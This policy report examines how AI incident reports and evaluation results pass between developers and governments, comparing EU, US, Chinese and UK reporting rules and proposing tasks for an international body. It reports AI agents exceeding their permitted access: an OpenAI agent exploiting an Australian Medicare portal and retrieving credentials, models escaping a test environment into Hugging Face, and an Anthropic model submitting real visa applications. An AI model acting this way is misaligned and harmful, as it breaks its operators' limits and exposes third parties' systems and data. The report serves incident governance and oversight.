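# Sharing AI incident reports and evaluation results between developers and governments: what an international body could do

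## What does sharing AI data with governments mean, and what could an international body add?

Companies that develop advanced AI models hold most of the information about what those models can do and how they have failed. Governments mainly want AI incident reports and evaluation results. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Evaluation results are the outcomes of structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Some laws require developers to share some of this information, and developers volunteer some of the rest, but there are few established arrangements for sharing it between countries.

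This matters because the developer may see an event while people in another country bear the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can see that its model has helped someone with a chemical weapon, or that someone has copied the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). It can't see what follows, because that happens outside its own systems. The authorities where the harm occurs can see the damage but lack the logs that would explain it. There may be no channel connecting the two. After an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026, the company told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

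Such cases may be fairly common. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga estimated that four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The executive's own count, based on the developers' reports and documented instances, is most likely over 80.

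### The parties and the data

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI deals first with its home government. Several governments now have an AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced models, though some use a different name. The American one, part of the standards agency NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). "Super intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

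An affected foreign government is that of any other state whose citizens, companies or systems an incident reaches. It may have no legal authority over the developer. Among twenty middle powers, reporting duties for AI model providers exist almost entirely in the EU, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). An international body would act as an intermediary between these parties. Its members would be states, and it would receive data from governments or directly from developers.

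One kind of data is the incident report, an account of something that has happened. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it found the real one when the practice copy failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

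Whether the visa episode was an "incident" depends on the definition. It seems to fit the one in guidance that three US agencies published the same month, which covers any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. The EU's AI Act counts only serious outcomes such as death, grave damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The episode probably doesn't meet that definition.

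A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. One case Gomez and colleagues examined was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The actual damage rated 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Any country where people use similar software would have reason to want the details.

Evaluation results can come from tests run before or after a model's release. Before release, testers might check whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. After release, they might repeat the test on a new version, or on the same version once it can access the internet. A foreign government can learn of a capability from an early result before the model reaches its territory, and a later result can show that the early one is out of date.

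Threat information is about people who attack or misuse models. It includes jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), routes of attack, and traces that let a defender recognise a particular attacker. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on a competitor's model in another country.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, though people often use the first two terms interchangeably. The Forum is an industry association whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table follows the comparison in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

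| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an event, within a set period | At once, when someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Several ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Reporting companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

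In the visa-form case, response would mean cutting off the agent's access to the live site. Reporting would mean formally notifying the authorities. Sharing would mean warning other developers that an agent may look for the real website when a mock-up fails to load.

The Frontier Model Forum has practical reasons for keeping the three apart. If joining a sharing forum exposes a company to new reporting duties, the company will share less there. And a law that requires reports does not by itself ensure that anyone can act on them. The Forum also prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels, because it fears that broad mandates would overwhelm regulators with minor reports. Its members are the companies that would have to comply with such mandates, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI,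 recommends the opposite, that mandatory reporting should extend to near misses, but the distinction is useful whichever side is right.

For an affected foreign government, the weak point of incident reporting is that it goes only one way. A report sent only to the regulator in the developer's home country doesn't help anyone else until someone passes it on.

### Five tasks for an international body

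Governments already meet to discuss AI, but most lack a routine for exchanging information about it. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that 14 had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and evaluation protocols. Only seven had such arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to August 2026, so it would have missed confidential channels.

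An international body could set a common format, keep a contact list, act as a clearing house, hold data in confidence, and analyse what its members pool. These functions differ considerably in cost and in the trust they require, and a body could start with one or two.

A common format is needed because a report written for one authority may be of little use to another. Sidhu and colleagues compared three reporting templates. The European Commission asks for a product's database number, serial number and software version. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts more weight on the setting, including how autonomously the system was acting and whether several systems were interacting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks for technical documents such as model cards. Even dates can be ambiguous, since the "end date" in the Commission's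 template could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. National forms could still differ as long as they shared a core set of fields with agreed meanings.

Evaluation results need the same treatment. The World Internet Conference points out that different benchmarks and test tasks can lead to different conclusions about the same model, so a foreign government can learn little from a score without its test conditions. Governments already have some work to build on. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that some countries, including the Netherlands, already use the OECD's format for internal information sharing. In October 2026, Singapore proposed a voluntary pilot that would begin with shared incident categories, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

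The contact list would need the fewest resources. For each member state and major developer, it would name an office that can receive sensitive notices securely and knows what to do with them. With such a list, OpenAI would not have had to use a public mailbox, though the delay would still have occurred. The World Internet Conference suggests similar specialist contact points, along with agreed criteria for escalating an incident and deadlines for responding.

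A clearing house goes further by receiving reports, putting them in a common form and passing them to those entitled to see them, so it needs a rule for deciding who is told about what. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in sequence, that sort incidents into three grades: "escalate", when countries must coordinate; "alert", when others should know or may need help; and "discard", when no international response is needed. Theft of model weights and assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are escalated immediately, even before anyone has confirmed harm. A near miss leads to an alert if it exposes a flaw that other systems or countries share.

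The team tried the criteria on ten cases. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Some governments would surely have wanted to hear about it, so a clearing house could not rely on a flow chart alone to sort reports. The clearing house would also need a mandate. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for comparable tests, common grades of incident and secure channels, but, as 林 (2026) observed in *AI事故誰通報？*, he did not name a body to receive the reports.

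Developers and states will send their most sensitive material only to a body that can keep it confidential. This requires control over who sees the data and how they use it. Under originator control, the supplier of the information decides who else may receive it. Under purpose limitation, recipients may use it only for stated purposes. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 based on purpose limitation, which lets them use what they receive for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or designing evaluations. The Forum reports concrete security improvements at member firms in the first year but gives no figures. Sharing is also easier among six companies with similar concerns than among dozens of states, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments.

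Finally, a body that holds many reports can find patterns that no single report contains. If five countries each learn of one agent that left its test environment by the same route, only someone who sees all five reports can tell that the problem is recurring. Gomez and colleagues illustrate how harm accumulates with the AI system Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole series rates 4 or 5. Hoefer adds that a collection of reports can show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. All of this depends on the common format, because analysts cannot count events together if their sources describe them in incompatible terms.

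### Coordination without enforcement

The five tasks give the body no power over companies or states. It would not write safety rules, inspect laboratories or punish anyone. A government that received an alert would decide for itself whether to warn its hospitals, restrict a model or do nothing.

One good reason to keep the functions separate is that sharing depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing erodes quickly once participants expect penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. An office that also issued fines would probably receive fewer candid accounts. But a body with no power to compel reports learns only what others choose to send it. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed Reuters, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in October 2026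 that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Their objection has force where developers stay silent, but the international body need not compel them itself, because national law can require developers to report and the body can pass the reports on.

Writing on international AI institutions mostly treats information exchange as one duty of a larger agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, lists four IAEA functions that could carry over to AI: setting safety standards, monitoring compliance through inspections, maintaining an emergency response system, and facilitating information-sharing. The IAEA reports to its member states and the UN Security Council but has no authority to take enforcement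 action itself, as the case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) instead divides the functions among four model institutions and leaves open whether new or existing organisations should take them on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals for hybrids that borrow from nuclear, climate and aviation bodies.

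The closest match to a body that only handles information is the global AI observatory proposed in *The world needs a global AI observatory*, an article by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues on the MIT Sloan School of Management website. Its first job would be a standardised database of incidents. It would also keep a registry of the most important AI systems, gather evidence on AI's effects and publish an annual report, but it would leave prescriptions to governments. The proposal is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is only partly comparable because climate scientists publish most of what the panel assesses, while companies hold much of the evidence on AI failures privately. The proposal does not explain how the observatory would protect confidential data.

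### Why public incident databases cannot replace it

Several public databases of AI incidents already exist, the best known being the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. Researchers have learned a good deal from them about recurring kinds of harm, but they rely heavily on news reports, supplemented by submissions from the public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how an event is recorded only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure and the facts then reach someone willing to report it. A chatbot that shocks an American user is easily recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be, because the harm is diffuse and no journalist takes it up.

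Volunteers submit only a very small fraction of media-covered incidents to the databases, and almost all of those come from English-language reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). One prolific contributor described running out of time to search for further reports on an incident. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that entries can take weeks or months to appear and that technical failures attract little press when nobody dies. The databases are also hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that two of them, which held 905 and 657 incidents in May 2024, structured their data differently.

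Better funding could shorten the delays and widen the range of languages, but it could not supply unpublished evaluation results or near misses recorded only in a company's logs. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute such records themselves, but he acknowledges in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened on the scale he wanted. Companies fear that a written record of harm will end up in court, and governments find it politically hard to collect data that could increase the liabilities of powerful firms.

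## What must AI developers tell governments today?

Legislatures can require developers to report what they won't share voluntarily, but so far few have. The EU, California and New York have passed reporting laws designed for advanced AI. China's rules are older and mostly concern unlawful content, while the US federal government and the UK rely on promises, requests and agreements. An international body could not pass on information that these arrangements fail to collect.

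The table compares the arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidential? | Other governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice probably from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority, which notifies the Commission | Yes | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |
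| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law | US federal government only |
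| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours | The state | Broadly as in California | No express route abroad |
| US task force statement (October 2026) | All AI companies | "Incidents", undefined | "Immediately" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| China, 2023 content rules | Providers of generative AI and deepfake services | Unlawful content and misuse by users | No fixed number of days | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Not specified | No express route abroad |
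| UK, testing agreements | Developers that agree to take part | None; the institute tests models by arrangement | None | AI Security Institute | By agreement | Depends on the agreement |

### The European Union

The EU has two reporting duties. One of them, Article 73 of the EU AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive fields such as employment, migration or biometrics, and those inside regulated products such as medical devices. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest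 later.

The duty can also apply to providers based outside the Union. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the clause that extends the Act to these providers whenever people in the Union use their systems' output. An American or Chinese company could therefore have to send a report to a Dutch authority while its own government receives none.

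Few companies, if any, have to file such a report yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them so that the necessary standards would be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that define high-risk systems, and it may formally have kept its original date. That would make little difference, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems can hardly apply before any system legally counts as high-risk. To prepare for the earlier date, the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and planned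 a final version for August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, which covers the leading developers' main models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine these providers since August 2026.

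A Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply, turns "without undue delay" into numbers of days. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives them as follows:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
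- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, adds that each report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Signatories must also watch for incidents that others report, for instance in the press or public databases, and keep their records for at least five years.

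Gomez and colleagues identify a gap in the Act's harm-based definition. The five-day category helps fill it, because a signatory to the Code would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had misused them yet. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report under Article 55, which doesn't set a deadline in days.

Before releasing a model, signatories must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, including how they tested the model and what they found. Under the other regimes, governments mostly get evaluation results from what developers publish or from voluntary testing.

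### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

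Four kinds of event count as critical:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and harm such as death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

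Only the last of these applies without confirmed harm. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's visa-form case would probably not have qualified, since nobody was physically harmed and the model was not trying to deceive its developer.

SB 53 also requires developers to share some information about their models before any incident occurs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office will publish an annual report with anonymised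 information about incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it close to California's SB 53. The main difference in incident reporting is the deadline. Large developers will have to report to New York within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, which could be more than a week before they have to tell California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

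### The US federal government

No U.S. federal statute or regulation requires AI developers to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to a commentary by Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. They add that bills on incident reporting and model oversight have stalled in Congress. Another bill, the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents but is still a proposal.

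The US government once required some AI developers to share evaluation results. From January 2024, developers of models that might threaten national security had to give the Commerce Department their safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The Biden administration based this requirement on a 1950 defence production law. The department would not say which companies the rule covered. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

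Its replacement is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit models for government testing before release and rules out mandatory approval (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). In August the administration discussed its framework for these models with the leading companies but kept the text private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Foreign governments therefore can't easily tell what the American tests cover or what a good result means. In July the administration also set up a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems find (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). This is useful for defenders, but it concerns flaws in ordinary software rather than failures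 of the AI itself.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the resulting reports. The accord does not send this information beyond the company's own board. Lee and Hedlin note that it contains no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines.

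The administration took a harder line on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced five days earlier, responded with a statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat, and that this "is not optional".

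The statement leaves open most of what a reporting rule would specify. It does not define an incident, so it could cover anything from stolen weights to a chatbot's wrong answer. It cites no statute and sets no penalty. Anthropic had contacted the task force, but the statement does not specify where other companies should send their reports.

Even the word "immediately" is unclear. Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The company discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Whether that was late depends on whether the delay is measured from the event, from its discovery or from when the company understands what happened. Companies that value good relations with Washington will probably treat the statement as binding, but it's hard to see what a court could enforce.

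The task force has since worked on a reporting system but has not announced a rule. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until February 2027 to make recommendations. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later the chair, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was still considering mandatory requirements at that point, which suggests that its leaders did not think their own statement had settled the matter.

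US officials may eventually want more than self-reporting. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, said the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). On 3 December, officials met the AI accord's signatories and set dates for hiring auditors and putting internal controls in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no milestone for reporting incidents to the government.

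### China and the UK

Chinese providers have had reporting duties since 2023. Under the interim measures on generative AI, they must promptly remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary, and report the content and any misuse by users. Similar rules for deepfakes require reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies. The Future of Life Institute notes that the measures are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a foreign company's systems, its provider might not have to report it under either set of rules, although China's general cybersecurity law could still apply.

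Some information also reaches the Chinese government in other ways. The developer Z.ai told the institute that it has a 24-hour protocol and named contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats. Using that information is also difficult. According to Lee and Hedlin in Delo, several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack the skills to judge advanced models. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's logs.

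The UK has no law that requires AI developers to report incidents. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements, often before release, so it gets evaluation results mainly by running the tests itself. It is well funded for this work, with an annual budget that Lee and Hedlin put at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart. But its access to models depends on the cooperation of developers and, in practice, of their home government. The Trump administration reportedly asked American companies not to give the institute unreleased models, then dropped the request in October 2026.

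### How well have companies kept voluntary promises?

Much of what governments receive still depends on companies' promises, and companies have a mixed record of keeping them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. One was to share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and with governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested whether the companies had kept these commitments.

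The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53% overall. On the four indicators for information sharing, the results were:

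| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |
| Shared information with governments | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |

The perfect score means little because every company earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and the team found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing with governments. They earned the point by signing memoranda that allowed the institute to test their models, regardless of what information they then provided.

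The low score may also understate how much the companies shared with governments. They had not promised to publicise what they shared, and the researchers could not have found a confidential exchange. The safest reading is that only two of the sixteen companies had public evidence of a channel for giving a government non-public safety information.

The Future of Life Institute examined eight developers in November 2025 and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American ones. Two of the five had promised to warn governments about dangerous models. Anthropic would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model was dangerous enough to need stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard. Google DeepMind would "aim to share" information with appropriate authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found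 no comparable pledge from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Neither promise assures a foreign government of a warning, because Anthropic's covers only the U.S. government and Google DeepMind's lets the company decide which authorities are appropriate. Four of the five had also joined the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, but it only covers sharing between companies.

SB 53 now requires the leading American developers to report at least the most serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic published an account of its October cases, though Curi and colleagues note that it did not name the affected systems.

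This is an improvement on December 2025, when a director at the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that the government typically learned of AI failures from the media (Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025)). But companies still decide most of what they disclose and when, and the State Department heard of the first visa application about five months after the model submitted it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the building blocks of a national safety system. The scores suggest that the commitments would need specific duties and some way of checking compliance before such a system could rely on them much.

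### Which reports can leave the country?

Only the EU has an explicit legal route for passing confidential AI reports to foreign governments. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so a report to one member state also reaches the EU level. Article 78 requires everyone who handles this information to keep it confidential, but it lets the Commission and member states exchange it where necessary with foreign regulators with whom they have confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection. Article 78 also covers what providers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office.

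This route would only partly suit an international body. Article 78 allows multilateral as well as bilateral arrangements, so the EU could agree terms with a group of members at once. However, the permitted recipients are "regulatory authorities of third countries", so the Commission probably could not give reports to the body itself, although the body might help regulators exchange them. A country without an AI regulator, such as the US or the UK, might also struggle to name an authority that qualifies.

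California is the most serious bottleneck for international sharing, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there. The state's Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include foreign governments, so a Californian report would have to go through the federal government, where no AI law governs what happens next. Federal officials could send the report abroad but have no duty to, and they would have to comply with general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act, which bars them from disclosing confidential business information without legal authority. New York's RAISE Act does not appear to offer a more direct route.

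No published rules govern how the US task force handles the reports it receives, so the administration decides where to send them. It could use the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026. China's content rules don't themselves include a way to pass reports on. The UK's AI Security Institute can presumably share test results only as far as its agreements with developers allow.

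Some information can reach other governments without permission from the government that receives a developer's reports. Anyone can read the risk summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. A developer can also contact the country concerned directly, as OpenAI eventually did with Australia, since none of the American or European reporting laws forbids it.

Developers send California quarterly summaries of their internal use of models. The state's power to forward documents appears to cover incident reports but not these summaries, so there may be no way for them to reach even the federal government. The summaries can describe risks from models that a company has not yet released, while other governments would still have time to prepare.

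## How do incident reports and test results cross borders now?

Few legal routes exist for sharing incident reports abroad, so a foreign government usually learns of an AI incident only if the developer decides to tell it. Its access to test results depends on agreements between AI security institutes and companies, and on whether the developer's home government objects. OpenAI's notice to Australia in September 2026 is an unusually well-documented example of a developer telling a foreign government about an incident, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

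### The Australian case

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent about government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the agent was supposed to answer from published statistics but had trouble finding them.

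The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password.

OpenAI did not notice at the time. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and the company began to search earlier training and evaluation runs for similar cases. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used the released documents.

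| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
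| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute now know | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after identifying the incident. If the deadlines had run from 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, 17 August under the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice, and 27 August under California's 15-day limit. Probably none of these rules applied to the case, and none would have required a report to the Australian government.

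Detection took even longer than notification, and a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not shorten the time to detection. It seems that nobody knew about the breach until OpenAI searched its logs. The Australian government's own systems had missed it, and Albanese said the government's investigation would also look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

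Another nine days passed inside the Australian government. The email was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where the public reports such things. It explained that an OpenAI model had found and used the flaw, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the agency's staff treated it as a report of a possible software flaw and escalated it only after verifying it. A direct contact in the national cyber security office could have saved most of those nine days.

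### Did the extra time make the notice better?

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro reported. Checking first is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and embarrasses the sender. But the notice OpenAI emailed on 10 September still appears to have contained an important error. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement of 28 September said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. An agency whose credentials may have leaked needs to replace them quickly, so the credential access was probably among the most useful facts for Services Australia to know.

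There is another reason not to wait for a complete analysis, which is that the developer may be unable to finish it alone. OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies, described in the statement that Gibson reproduces:

- In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health agency's reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's own policies.
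- In New South Wales, a model used the crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool, which supplies credentials for certain requests, and got back configuration details and logs as well as data about the website.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get around access controls failed, and the material that agents downloaded appears to have been public.

OpenAI found no access to individual medical or crime records in any of these cases. The last one was at most a near miss. The Victorian agency was in a better position than OpenAI to judge whether the Victorian case was a breach, but it could only do so once it knew about the access.

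OpenAI has since accepted much of this. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports. By then it was monitoring models in training in real time, with alarms for unauthorised internet use, so it no longer had to find such events months later in old logs.

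More old cases may emerge. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, so some governments could receive notices about events that are almost a year old.

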